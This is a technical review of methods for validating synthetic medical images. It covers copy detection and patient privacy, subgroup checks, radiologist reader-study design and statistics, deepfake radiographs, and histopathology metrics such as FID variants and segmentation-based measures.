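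Comparing pixels can fail to identify copies that have been flipped, slightly rotated or changed in contrast. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* tested several methods on 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic brain MRI slices, which three experts had sorted into exact duplicates, near duplicates and unrelated pairs. On aligned pairs, SSIM had an F1 score of 94%, averaged over the three categories, but this dropped to 30% when the images were altered in these ways. A neural network trained to recognise the same anatomy despite such changes scored 85% on aligned pairs and 81% on altered ones. Even so, it correctly classified only 58% of the exact duplicates among the altered pairs, partly because it labelled borderline cases as near duplicates.

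Dar and colleagues, whose generators often copied patients' scans, also used a trained network to detect copies. They set its threshold so that about 5% of training scans would exceed it even without copying. A person checked samples of 100 pairs by eye and found that the network had detected 81% to 100% of the copies and wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the other images. Two experts also graded 50 flagged X-rays. Each judged that 6 were not copies, while one classified 6 as exact copies and the other classified 13. The rest had small structural differences from the original, such as a missing vessel, so most of the flagged X-rays were recognisable versions of a patient's scan rather than duplicates. Of 25 flagged small CT volumes of the heart's arteries, however, the experts classified 16 and 22 as exact copies.

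In the brain MRI comparison, the same method identified fewer than 2% of the exact duplicates. The researchers had retrained it on their own images and kept its original rule for setting the threshold. A detector that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another. Before relying on a detector, an evaluator can plant copies of training scans among the synthetic images, some flipped, shifted or slightly altered, and count how many it finds.

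False alarms also need checking, because they become more common as the number of synthetic images grows. When Dar and colleagues searched for copies of X-rays that had not been used to train their generator, the detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of them as memorised with 5,000 synthetic images, 5.9% with 10,000 (the number used in the main experiment) and 9.5% with 20,000. The detector flagged 32.6% of the training X-rays as memorised, so most of those matches probably reflect real copying.

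The CT results of Seyfarth and colleagues are harder to interpret. They set their threshold using the closest match for each training scan among only 39 held-out scans, then searched for matches among 800 synthetic ones. A larger pool contains closer matches by chance, so their counts of 129 to 454 memorised scans out of 800 are probably too high. For X-rays, both pools had 5,000 images. They counted 620 of 10,000 training images (6.2%) as memorised by the generator with the lowest FID, barely more than the 5% expected without copying.

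Other recent evidence suggests that copying varies widely. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) reports only mild memorisation, under a stricter rule that required two encoders to agree. It found less copying when the generator worked on more strongly compressed images, whereas Seyfarth and colleagues generally found more. The two studies used different data and detectors, so the effect of compression remains unsettled.

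The effect of training is clearer. Dar and colleagues found that longer training increased copying and that larger training sets reduced the share of patients copied. Randomly flipping and rotating the training X-rays cut that share from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. For small CT volumes of the heart's arteries, with 242 training examples, flipping and rotating reduced it only from 40.5% to 36.0% in a comparable model. These changes can also reduce image quality, and flipping an X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

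The most direct control is to search the same set of synthetic images for matches to training patients and to held-out patients. Because both groups are compared with the same images, the size of the set no longer biases the comparison. If the generator has not copied anyone, both groups should have equally close matches. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) applies this method with three separately trained encoders.

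### Checking each group and each finding

Copying may be concentrated in rare groups. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* cites evidence that generators memorise examples from small classes more readily. A low overall copying rate could hide a high rate among patients with a rare disease, who may also be the easiest to identify. The evaluator should report the rate for each group.

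Counting cases can reveal that a group is missing when a distance measure does not. Suppose 2% of real patients have a certain disease. A generator with the right rate would produce about 20 cases in 1,000 synthetic images, and the chance of it producing none is about two in a billion. In 100 images that chance is 13%, so finding none would be weak evidence of a fault.

Counting requires recognising the disease in each image, and for large sets developers often use a classifier to do this. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) used an X-ray classifier to track 11 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures, in synthetic images, and tracked FID alongside them. It recorded each finding's average probability and the number of images in which that probability exceeded 0.5.

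Classifier errors can hide the absence of a rare disease from synthetic images. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy images. If 2% of images show the disease, it flags about 65 per 1,000. If the generator never produces the disease, it still flags about 50. The evaluator should run the same classifier on held-out real scans and ask an expert to examine some of the positive images from both sets.

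A generator with a much better FID can also look worse when judged on individual findings. Seyfarth and colleagues used a model trained on CT scans and radiology reports to score 18 kinds of abnormality in each image, though these scores are not diagnoses. Two of their CT generators had FIDs that differed by a factor of 14, yet the one with the worse FID was closer to real scans on 12 of the 18 abnormalities.

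Each subgroup needs its own real-to-real baseline with the same number of images. The evaluator should also check variety within each subgroup, because a generator can produce the right proportion of images for a group but make them nearly identical, as many entries in the AAPM challenge did with fatty breasts. Not every subgroup check covers these points. The consistency measure in Kahaki and colleagues' scorecard, for example, mainly concerns whether the information accompanying the images is equally complete across groups.

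### Finding single abnormal images

Some faults affect so few images that even a subgroup average would miss them. Kahaki and colleagues address this with a constraint violation rate, the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule. A rule might limit skull thickness or exclude cell shapes that do not occur in the body. Anatomical counts, such as one heart per chest, would also work as rules.

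In their demonstration, Kahaki and colleagues mostly used ranges observed in real images as the rules. Such ranges need a baseline too, because new real images can also fall outside them. If a feature's range comes from 16 real images, a seventeenth has a 2 in 17 chance (12%) of falling outside it. With 20 unrelated features, about 92% of new real images would break at least one rule. Rules based on anatomy avoid this problem, but someone has to write them and measure the structures reliably.

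In a September 2026 paper in *Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging*, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA took a different approach to the distorted breast outlines in synthetic mammograms. Their program traces the outline of the breast, divides it into 64 sections and measures how sharply each one turns. It then counts how many sections turn gently, moderately or sharply, so the result depends less on the size of the breast.

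An algorithm called an isolation forest learns what is normal from real mammograms by repeatedly splitting them at random values of these counts until each image stands alone. An unusual image needs few splits because few others resemble it. The number of splits needed for a synthetic image gives its anomaly score. The method requires no examples of faulty images, so it can find distortions that nobody anticipated.

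Three imaging scientists tested the program's ranking by comparing pairs of images and choosing the one with the more abnormal shape. For each of two synthetic datasets, they saw every pairing of 30 images. Ten came from the 1% that the program ranked as most anomalous, ten from the next 9% and ten from the remaining 90%. In the two datasets, the scientists chose images from the top 1% in 66% and 68% of the pairings that included them, compared with 37% and 39% for images from the remaining 90%. If the scientists had always chosen top-1% images over the others, the figure would have been about 84%, because top-1% images were also paired with each other.

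The areas under the curve were 0.97 and 0.91, with the scientists' choices as the correct answer. This is good agreement, but a third of the test images came from the most extreme 1%, so we can't tell from these figures how many faulty images the program would miss in a full dataset. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that the program could make finding faulty images 14 times more efficient than random checking. They treat the share of pairings an image wins as the share of flagged images that are faulty, so the true gain could be quite different.

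The program also flagged some real mammograms, including ones with skin folds, poor positioning or unusual outlines, which surgical scars can cause. Deleting everything it flags could therefore remove legitimate variety from a synthetic set, so a person should review the flagged images first. No radiologists took part in the test, and the researchers did not study whether the distortions affect diagnosis. The program examines only the outline, so a mammogram with a normal shape but impossible tissue inside would pass. The researchers are developing a separate method for the tissue.

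## Asking expert readers to judge the images

A program that checks the outline of a breast will miss impossible tissue inside it, but a radiologist looking at the whole mammogram might not. In a reader study, experts judge real and synthetic images under a fixed protocol. The protocol matters a great deal, as three studies of the same generator show. RoentGen is a diffusion model from Stanford that draws chest X-rays from text:

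| | Schuit and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Tordjman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3 | 16 | 17 |
| RoentGen images | 160 | 30 | 55 |
| Viewing | Pairs, "don't know" allowed | Single images | Single images |
| Correct answers | 50% of decisions (including a GAN's images) | 80% | 70% |

Someone could cite the first result as proof that RoentGen's images pass for real, or the second as proof that they don't.

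### Separate questions for realism and correctness

An image can look real and show the wrong disease, so readers should say what an image shows as well as whether it is real. Ideally, they make the diagnosis first, before they know that some images are synthetic. In GazeVal, a study by Wong and colleagues, radiologists described the findings in 60 chest X-rays and, about ten days later, sorted the same X-rays into real and synthetic, while a camera tracked their eyes both times. A diagnosis took about 29 seconds, and their gaze covered about 86% of the image. Sorting took 8 or 9 seconds and covered 76%, and the areas viewed in the two tasks overlapped by only 73%. A radiologist who is looking for fakes may therefore overlook the part of the image that shows the disease.

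Eye tracking was less useful for telling the images apart. During diagnosis, the radiologists spent 28 seconds on a real X-ray and 30 on a synthetic one, and their gaze covered almost the same share of each. Their gaze rested longest in different places on real and synthetic X-rays, but Wong and colleagues don't compare two sets of real X-rays, which might have differed just as much. The study's diagnostic score was also lenient. It counted a diagnosis as correct if it included any finding from the original report, so a false finding in a synthetic image would not have lowered the score.

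Schuit and colleagues tested correctness more strictly, because they included images that were meant not to show a finding. Their three readers, a radiologist with 13 years of experience and two residents, judged whether the label fitted each of 480 X-rays. A third of the X-rays were real, a third came from a GAN and a third from RoentGen. The table shows how often the readers saw each finding:

| Finding | Images meant to show it (real, GAN, RoentGen) | Images meant not to show it (real, GAN, RoentGen) |
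|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 70%, 61%, 83% | 5%, 2%, 2% |
| Enlarged heart outline | 85%, 93%, 100% | 30%, 20%, 47% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 48%, 40%, 92% | 37%, 21%, 78% |
| Lung opacity | 42%, 7%, 27% | 7%, 7%, 38% |

The readers saw atelectasis in 78% of the RoentGen images that were supposed to lack it, so the high figure in the first column does not show that the model is good at atelectasis. The prompt for those images was "No atelectasis", and the model may have responded to the name of the disease but not to the "No". With lung opacity, the readers saw the finding more often in the images meant to lack it than in those meant to have it. The atelectasis problem does not show up in overall accuracy, since the readers agreed with the label for 57% of RoentGen's images and 55% of the real ones. Each percentage comes from only about 20 images, but the gap for atelectasis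 is too large to be chance.

The real X-rays are essential to this comparison because experts also disagree with the labels of real images. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated 180 brain images separately for realness, image quality and health. They gave varied health scores even to the real scans without known disease.

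Another way to test correctness is to ask readers what they would do next. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes a task in which medical students and doctors choose follow-up steps, such as blood tests or antibiotics, for real and synthetic X-rays. A fault that changes those choices is more serious than one that only reveals that the image is synthetic.

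### Setting up the study

Readers can judge images one at a time or in pairs of one real and one synthetic image. Judging single images is closer to clinical work, where no real counterpart is available. Pairs are better for finding small faults, especially if both images show the same patient, as in one task in the counterfactual study, because the reader then does not have to allow for differences between patients. Readers shown pairs should have to choose between the two images, because even when they are unsure, their guesses might be right more often than chance. Schuit and colleagues let readers answer that they did not know, and they did so about 42% of the time.

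If 80% of the images are synthetic, a reader who calls every image synthetic is right 80% of the time. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, that reader is right only half the time. Readers should know that the set contains both kinds, but they should not know the exact proportion, because they may adjust their later answers to match it.

The images should have the resolution readers use at work. Clinical X-rays have at least 15 times as many pixels as the ones Schuit and colleagues showed their readers, who also could not adjust the contrast. These limits probably made both faults and disease harder to see. For CT and MRI, readers should be able to scroll through the whole volume. A generator that creates each slice separately can produce a vessel that jumps sideways from one slice to the next, and no single slice would show the error.

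Blinding readers requires matching the image files as well as hiding the labels. If the real images are compressed and the synthetic ones are not, or only the real ones carry a side marker, readers can sort them without looking at the anatomy. Cropping, compressing and converting both sets in the same way prevents this.

Specialty seems to matter more than experience when choosing readers. In the study by Tordjman and colleagues, accuracy did not depend on years of practice, but musculoskeletal radiologists did better than other specialists. Some researchers use readers with less training. In *CT-based AI system for quantitative and integrated management*, 20 medical trainees tried to tell real chest CT from synthetic. If trainees fail to spot the synthetic scans, a chest radiologist still might.

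Readers also need practice with the software and the questions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* is about a different use of AI, but its pilot is a good model. Before the main study, the researchers used 28 separate cases to test the viewing software, the wording of the questions and the timing. A pilot might have helped Schuit and colleagues. Their readers could give "bone structure" or "image artifacts" as the reason for a choice, and used both for the same fault.

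### Accuracy, ROC area and agreement

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It combines sensitivity (here, the share of synthetic images the reader calls synthetic) with specificity (the share of real images the reader calls real). A reader who rarely calls any image synthetic can have an accuracy near 50% and still be able to tell the images apart.

To detect this, the evaluator can ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose a reader rates 100 real and 100 synthetic images from 1 (surely real) to 5 (surely synthetic):

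| Rating | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as "synthetic", sensitivity is 15%, specificity is 95% and accuracy is 55%. If a rating of 3 also counts, sensitivity is 50%, specificity is 80% and accuracy is 65%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of real images wrongly called synthetic, for every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.70 for this reader, is the probability that a random synthetic image gets a higher rating than a random real one, with ties counting as half.

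The ROC area also predicts how often a reader would pick the synthetic image from a random pair. The reader in the example would be right about 70% of the time with pairs and 55% or 65% of the time with single images, so accuracies from the two designs are not directly comparable.

In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged whether pituitary MRI images were real or synthetic and were right about 49% and 52% of the time. They called more than 80% of all the images real, whether or not they were. At that cut-off, they could not tell real images from synthetic ones. Because they favored one answer so strongly, only ratings could show whether they had some ability to do so.

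The usual measure of agreement between readers is kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which two readers agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In *RELICT-NI*, a study of copied brain scans, two raters agreed on whether 41 of 50 synthetic MRI angiograms (82%) were copies. The final verdict was that only five were, and when copies are this rare, raters can often agree by chance. Two raters who each labeled a random tenth of the scans as copies would also be expected to agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of zero.

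High agreement between readers also doesn't mean they are accurate, because they can share a mistaken idea of what a synthetic image looks like. The pituitary researchers report an agreement coefficient of 0.85 between readers who did no better than chance.

### Why chance-level guessing is weak evidence

Suppose a reader sorts 100 images and gets 55 right. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

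$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}},$$

or roughly 45% to 65%. This result is compatible with pure guessing, but also with a reader who is right almost two times out of three. The number of images needed for an 80% chance of showing that a reader is not guessing depends on the reader's true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 30 |
| 60% | about 195 |
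| 55% | about 780 |

A reader's accuracy can be only 55% even when one synthetic image in ten has an obvious fault. If the rest are perfect and the reader flags only the faulty ones, sensitivity is 10%, specificity is 100% and, in a set with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, accuracy is 55%. A study with 100 images would usually fail to distinguish this reader from one who guesses.

The evaluator can instead test for equivalence, as with radiomic features. Even if the reader is guessing, this test needs about 860 images to have the same 80% chance of showing that accuracy lies between 45% and 55%.

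Adding readers is no substitute for adding images, because a convincing image tends to fool everyone. If $m$ readers judge each image and their answers to the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, their $m$ answers are worth about $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With ten readers, 78 images and a correlation of 0.3, the 780 answers are worth about 210 independent ones.

Some images are much harder for radiologists to classify than others. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a survey in which Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh asked 182 radiologists to tell 20 synthetic images from 10 real ones. The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. The reported p-value for this gap was 0.19. It would have been far smaller if all 5,460 answers had been treated as independent,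 so the analysis presumably allowed for differences between images. One synthetic head CT fooled 76% of the radiologists.

Readers also differ in how well they detect synthetic images. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (July 2026), four radiologists looked for synthetic X-rays. Of one group of 320 synthetic images, they identified 41%, 30%, 46% and 5%. The average is 30%, with a confidence interval of about 28% to 33% if all 1,280 answers are treated as independent. But an estimate for radiologists in general rests on a sample of four people, so its interval is much wider, from about 1% to 59%.

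A mixed model can handle both kinds of variation. If $p$ is the probability that a reader identifies a synthetic image, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_{\text{reader}} + v_{\text{case}},$$

where $x$ is 1 for one way of generating the images and 0 for another, $u$ is larger for more suspicious readers and $v$ is larger for cases that are easier to spot. The July study used a model of this kind, with further terms for the disease and other factors. It let readers differ in overall suspicion but not in how much the generation method affected them, so its narrow confidence intervals may not hold for other radiologists.

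### Radiographs from general-purpose image models

Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested radiographs made with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in 2025. Seventeen radiologists from six countries assessed the quality of 154 radiographs of various body parts and gave diagnoses, without knowing that half were synthetic. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven mentioned AI. Once told that some of the radiographs were synthetic, the radiologists distinguished them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%. Their diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic radiographs, according to a summary in the urgent care journal JUCM.

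*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that individual radiologists' accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o images and from 62% to 78% on RoentGen's chest X-rays. In the abstract, however, the second range is the 95% confidence interval for the average of 70%, so individual radiologists probably varied more.

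The July 2026 study used newer models from OpenAI and Google. The researchers took 320 real X-rays with one of four diseases and had each model make two synthetic versions of every case. One version came from a text description alone. For the other, the model also received a normal X-ray from another patient of similar age and the same sex. The four radiologists then judged all 1,600 images one at a time:

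| Model and method | Synthetic images identified | FID |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from a normal X-ray | 30% | 53 |
| Google, from a normal X-ray | 38% | 105 |
| OpenAI, text only | 49% | 118 |
| Google, text only | 64% | 144 |

The radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 71% and 78% for the two groups of images generated from text alone, close to the 75% for GPT-4o a year earlier. The readers and body parts differed, but this does not suggest that images generated from text had become much harder to recognise. For the two groups that started from a real X-ray, the average was 61% and 65%. Much of the realism in those images may have come from the real patient's anatomy, because the models mostly had to add a disease to it.

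FID ranked the four groups in the same order as the radiologists did, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The best score was 53, compared with a real-to-real baseline of 43, but the gap would probably be wider if the baseline had used sets of the same size. The baseline compared sets of 160 images and the scores used sets of 320, and FID tends to be higher for smaller sets.

Each radiologist then saw the image-conditioned X-rays he or she had missed, this time beside the real X-ray of the same case, and had to pick the synthetic one. They chose correctly in 79% of the pairs for the OpenAI model and 84% for the Google model. The faults were therefore visible, but the radiologists had not recognised them without a comparison. One radiologist, who had missed 190 of the OpenAI images, now identified 187 of them.

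None of this shows that the X-rays were medically correct. The radiologists knew which disease and finding each image was supposed to show, but nobody asked them whether the image showed them.

According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, Cronshaw and Williams used a version of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model, fine-tuned on only 20 to 30 reference images. Radiologists classified 91% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 70% of the CT images. One possible reason is that a single CT image gives a radiologist much less to check than a normal CT examination, which contains hundreds of images. But the test had only 30 images across four types of scan, so a few unusually convincing ones could also explain the gap.

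### Synthetic lesions in real scans

Starting from a real scan also helps with CT. *A synthetic data-enabled artificial intelligence system for pan-tumour CT screening and diagnosis* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes PASTA-Gen, which inserts tumours, cysts and stones into scans of healthy organs. It sets the size, shape and density of each lesion by rules based on real lesions, then uses a diffusion model to remove visible artefacts.

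Four radiologists rated 590 real and 590 synthetic cases from 1 (completely unrealistic) to 5 (indistinguishable from real CT), without knowing which was which. Average ratings for the 15 types of synthetic lesion ranged from 4.23 to 4.73, and synthetic kidney cysts scored slightly higher than real ones. The radiologists also rated how well 750 synthetic lesions matched their written descriptions for shape, density, evenness, surface and invasion of nearby tissue. Averages for the 15 types ranged from 4.54 to 4.93.

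This is one of the larger tests of its kind, and it rightly separates realism from correctness. But an average score can be high even when some images fail badly. If 95% of the images score 4.7 and the other 5% score 1, the average is still 4.5. An ROC area for each lesion type would have shown how well the ratings separated real images from synthetic ones.

The real and synthetic cases were also not fully comparable. All the synthetic lesions were in scans from one Chinese hospital, while 350 of the 590 real cases came from public datasets, mostly collected elsewhere. If the radiologists found scans from their own hospital more natural, the synthetic cases had an advantage. The test of the descriptions used only the generator's own pairs of image and text. Including some deliberately wrong descriptions would have shown whether the radiologists were checking closely enough to object.

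### What readers notice and what they miss

Readers are good at detecting anatomy that makes no sense. The radiologists in GazeVal pointed out interrupted lung arteries, unrealistic bones and implausible medical devices. Tordjman and colleagues describe synthetic fractures that are too clean and often break only one side of the bone. Such faults would barely change texture features. Mirroring an X-ray would not change them at all, though a radiologist would probably notice it at once. Readers can also combine many weak clues, which may be why clinicians sorted the synthetic lung nodules better than a classifier using radiomic features did.

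But readers can miss errors that are easy to measure. Radiologists often view CT scans with a 400 HU range spread from black to white, so if a whole scan is 10 HU too bright, its grey values shift by only 2.5% of that range. Few people would see this, yet it could change a diagnosis, because doctors commonly consider an adrenal nodule benign if it measures below 10 HU on a scan without contrast agent.

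Faults in the set as a whole are just as hard to see when readers view images one at a time. In the study of brain images, one method's images looked almost as healthy to the radiologists as real scans did, but they lacked variety by a separate measure. Copies of training scans would also do well in a realism test, because they are nearly identical to real scans. When the raters in RELICT-NI saw synthetic head CTs beside similar training scans, they judged 45 of 50 to be copies. Readers can therefore detect copying, but only if the evaluator finds the closest training scans and shows them for comparison.

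A panel of readers can notice more than its members do separately. In GazeVal, individual radiologists were right about 80% of the time, but their majority vote was almost always right. The majority vote is therefore a better way to tell whether an image contains visible faults, while the individual rate better indicates how likely one doctor would be to spot them at work.

There is little direct evidence on whether training readers changes the result. In the Edinburgh survey, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI made a difference. Radiologists with a relevant specialty did slightly better than the others (80.7% compared with 76.9%). The paired test in the July study suggests that people can learn to see the faults, but the study did not measure whether the radiologists then did better on single images.

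Training could also stop readers from relying on false clues. Schuit and colleagues found that high transparency to X-rays and cut-off lungs were reliable signs of some RoentGen images. But the two residents mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones because they did not recognise pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips. An evaluator who wants to find as many faults as possible should first show readers labelled examples that are not in the test. If the aim is to find out whether synthetic images would deceive doctors in a hospital, this training would make the images seem easier to detect than they are.

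## Validating synthetic histopathology images

A microscope slide is too large to view all at once at full magnification, whereas a radiologist can scroll through a whole CT scan. In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology*, Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues (2025) divided 11,765 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, into about 634 million tissue patches, or roughly 54,000 patches and 2.7 billion pixels per slide. Their diffusion model generates images of at most 512 by 512 pixels, so covering the patches from one slide would take about 10,000 of them.

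Pathologists also need more than one magnification. They examine architecture at low power, such as whether glands are separate or fused, and single nuclei at high power. At 40-fold magnification, a pixel is usually about 0.25 micrometres (µm) wide, so a 512-pixel image is about 128 µm wide. A nucleus 8 µm across spans about 32 pixels, but many prostate glands would not fit in the image.

Colour varies with the laboratory and the scanner. For PLISM, the public collection used in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), researchers stained neighbouring slices of 46 types of human tissue with 13 haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) protocols and scanned them on seven scanners. An evaluator can use such images to measure how much a score changes with colour when the tissue is nearly the same.

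### Colour, nuclei and glands

To measure stain, software first converts brightness into optical density. If $I_0$ is the brightness of empty glass and $I_c$ that of a pixel in colour channel $c$, then

$$\text{OD}_c = -\log_{10}\frac{I_c}{I_0} = h\,a_c + e\,b_c,$$

where $h$ and $e$ are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are constants for how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. Three colour channels are enough to solve for the two amounts at every pixel. The other measurements need an outline of each nucleus or gland.

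| Measurement | Example | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain colour | Amount of each dye per pixel | Colour casts, pale or heavy staining | The right amount of dye in the wrong places |
| Nuclear size and shape | Area, roundness | Swollen, shrunken or jagged nuclei | Normal nuclei in the wrong tissue |
| Chromatin texture | Co-occurrence contrast inside the nucleus | Nuclei that are too smooth or too noisy | The wrong number of nuclei |
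| Spacing | Distance to the nearest other nucleus | Crowding, spacing that is too even | Broken glands with normal local spacing |
| Gland structure | Number of openings, gaps in the ring of cells | Fused or open glands | Abnormal nuclei in a well-formed gland |

Chromatin is the DNA and protein inside the nucleus, and its pattern helps pathologists recognise cancer. An 8 µm nucleus covers about 800 pixels at 40-fold magnification but only 200 at 20-fold, so the real and synthetic images have to be at the same magnification. Enlarging a 20-fold image doesn't restore the missing detail. PanNuke, a popular reference dataset, contains some images enlarged this way, and their chromatin may be smoother than it should be.

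If nuclei were scattered at random with density $\lambda$, their average nearest-neighbour distance would be $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, or 10 µm at 2,500 nuclei per square millimetre. Real nuclei take up space and form structures, so the evaluator should compare spacing in synthetic tissue with spacing in real tissue of the same type and use the formula only to adjust for density.

### How correct patches can form an impossible slide

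Average nuclear area, stain distribution and FID don't measure how patches are arranged when they are computed from the patches themselves. If someone cut a real slide into patches and shuffled them, all three would stay the same, but the slide would be anatomically impossible, with half a gland next to fat and surface cells deep inside the tissue.

A generator that fills a slide tile by tile could make a milder version of this error. Glands might stop at tile edges, or the staining might change every 128 µm. To look for such seams, the evaluator can compare the change in brightness across tile borders with the change between neighbouring pixels inside tiles. To look for larger errors, the evaluator can shrink the image. After a 16-fold reduction, a 512-pixel image covers about 2 mm of tissue, enough to show whether glands and layers fit together.

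Alfasly and colleagues cite two earlier models that address the problem. One generates images at several resolutions, and the other extends an image to any size while preserving long-range structure. Slides from such models still need the same checks.

### The program that finds the nuclei

Nuclear measurements also depend on the segmentation model that draws the outlines. For example, a set of real images and a set of synthetic images might each contain 1,000 nuclei of 50 µm². If the model merges 50 touching pairs in the real images, the output has 950 objects with an average area of 52.6 µm². If it merges 100 pairs in the synthetic images, perhaps because their edges are softer, the output has 900 objects averaging 55.6 µm². The synthetic nuclei then seem 6% larger, although they are the same size.

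*Autofluorescence Virtual Staining System for H&E Histology and Multiplex Immunofluorescence* notes that the threshold-based methods it used can have trouble separating overlapping cells. As with lesions, the evaluator should outline both sets by the same method and check a sample by eye. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with a second model.

*Segmentation-before-Staining Improves Structural Fidelity in Virtual IHC-to-Multiplex IF Translation* (2026) describes image translators that receive a segmentation model's map of probable nuclei as an extra input, which made nucleus counts more accurate. Counting the nuclei with the same segmentation model would partly compare that model with itself.

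### Encoders trained on pathology

An evaluator can compare real and synthetic images using features from an encoder trained on pathology slides, such as UNI, Virchow or Virchow2, instead of measurements chosen by hand. These features reflect both the tissue and the medical centre it came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such encoders and found that their sensitivity to the medical centre varied widely.

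The robustness index measures how far an encoder's features reflect tissue class rather than the centre an image came from. Among the patches with features most similar to a given patch, researchers count those with the same tissue class from another centre ($SO$) and those with a different class from the same centre ($OS$), then calculate $SO/(SO+OS)$. In the 2026 fine-tuning study, the index was 0.86 for Virchow2, 0.82 for Virchow and 0.47 for Phikon-v2, which means that $OS$ neighbours slightly outnumbered $SO$ neighbours for Phikon-v2. Further training on PLISM raised the index to between 0.84 and 0.91 for all seven encoders tested.

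A high index has a drawback when judging synthetic images, because an encoder that is insensitive to staining differences will probably also miss a colour cast. A direct colour measurement should therefore accompany it.

The choice of pathology encoder can also change the result. Alfasly and colleagues gave their generator a map of tissue types and, in one version, small crops of real tissue. On TCGA, the crops improved the Fréchet distance computed with UNI but worsened it with UNI's successor, UNI2. Recall fell with all 11 encoders. With UNI2, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.001, so most synthetic patches resembled real ones but covered about a thousandth of the real variety. On prostate slides from another dataset, the crops raised recall with every encoder.

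### The FDA study of August 2026

In *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation*, Kahaki, Li and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested whether scores computed with pathology encoders are better. They trained a separate diffusion model on each of four H&E datasets: MoNuSeg, TNBC, the 2018 Data Science Bowl and PanNuke. Each model generated tissue images from a map of nuclei. The first, "coarse" version produced images with a blue cast, and further training at a lower learning rate produced a "fine-tuned" version with more natural colours.

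FID should therefore fall between the two versions. The table shows how much it changed with each encoder:

| Dataset | Inception v3 (photographs) | UNI | Virchow | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNBC | −5% | +3% | −6% | +12% |
| Data Science Bowl | −8% | −20% | −10% | −12% |
| MoNuSeg | −39% | −23% | −23% | −28% |
| PanNuke | −8% | −17% | −26% | −14% |

The pathology encoders responded more strongly than the ordinary encoder on two datasets, but the ordinary encoder responded more strongly on MoNuSeg. On TNBC, two of the three pathology encoders gave the fine-tuned images worse scores. Kahaki and colleagues also cite the pathology encoders' much larger raw distances, but raw distances can't be compared across encoders.

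The study's main result concerns the Inception Score (IS). Its usual form takes the class probabilities that Inception v3 assigns to each generated image:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p(y|x)$ is the probability of class $y$ for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of that probability over all generated images. With two classes, the score is 2 if the network is certain about every image and puts half of them in each class, and 1 if it gives every image the same probabilities. The formula does not use real images, so a generator meant to produce tissue images could score well with images that look nothing like tissue.

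Kahaki and colleagues modified the Inception Score by replacing its class probabilities with normalised feature vectors. The modified score had a correlation of 0.61 with segmentation quality when it used pathology encoders and 0.07 when it used Inception v3. They call the Inception v3 version the original score, but it also uses feature vectors, so they compared encoders and did not test the standard Inception Score.

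They measured segmentation quality with AJI+, a variant of the aggregated Jaccard index that matches nuclei one to one and divides their total overlap by the total area involved. Unlike Dice, it penalises merged nuclei. If a program outlines two equal, touching nuclei as one object, Dice is 1 but AJI+ is only 1/3.

The correlation of 0.61 is based on very few points. The paper doesn't report how many, but the exact values (r = 0.6096, p = 0.0122) imply 16. These points aren't independent, because they come from only four datasets, which differ in how hard their nuclei are to segment. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.16 to 0.85 for this correlation and from −0.44 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.07.

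The table of results contains 14 correlations. If none of the scores were really related to segmentation, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 51% chance of at least one significant result. None of the 14 p-values is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0036. The paper also doesn't specify which of the three pathology encoders produced the 0.61, and it gives no correlation for ordinary FID.

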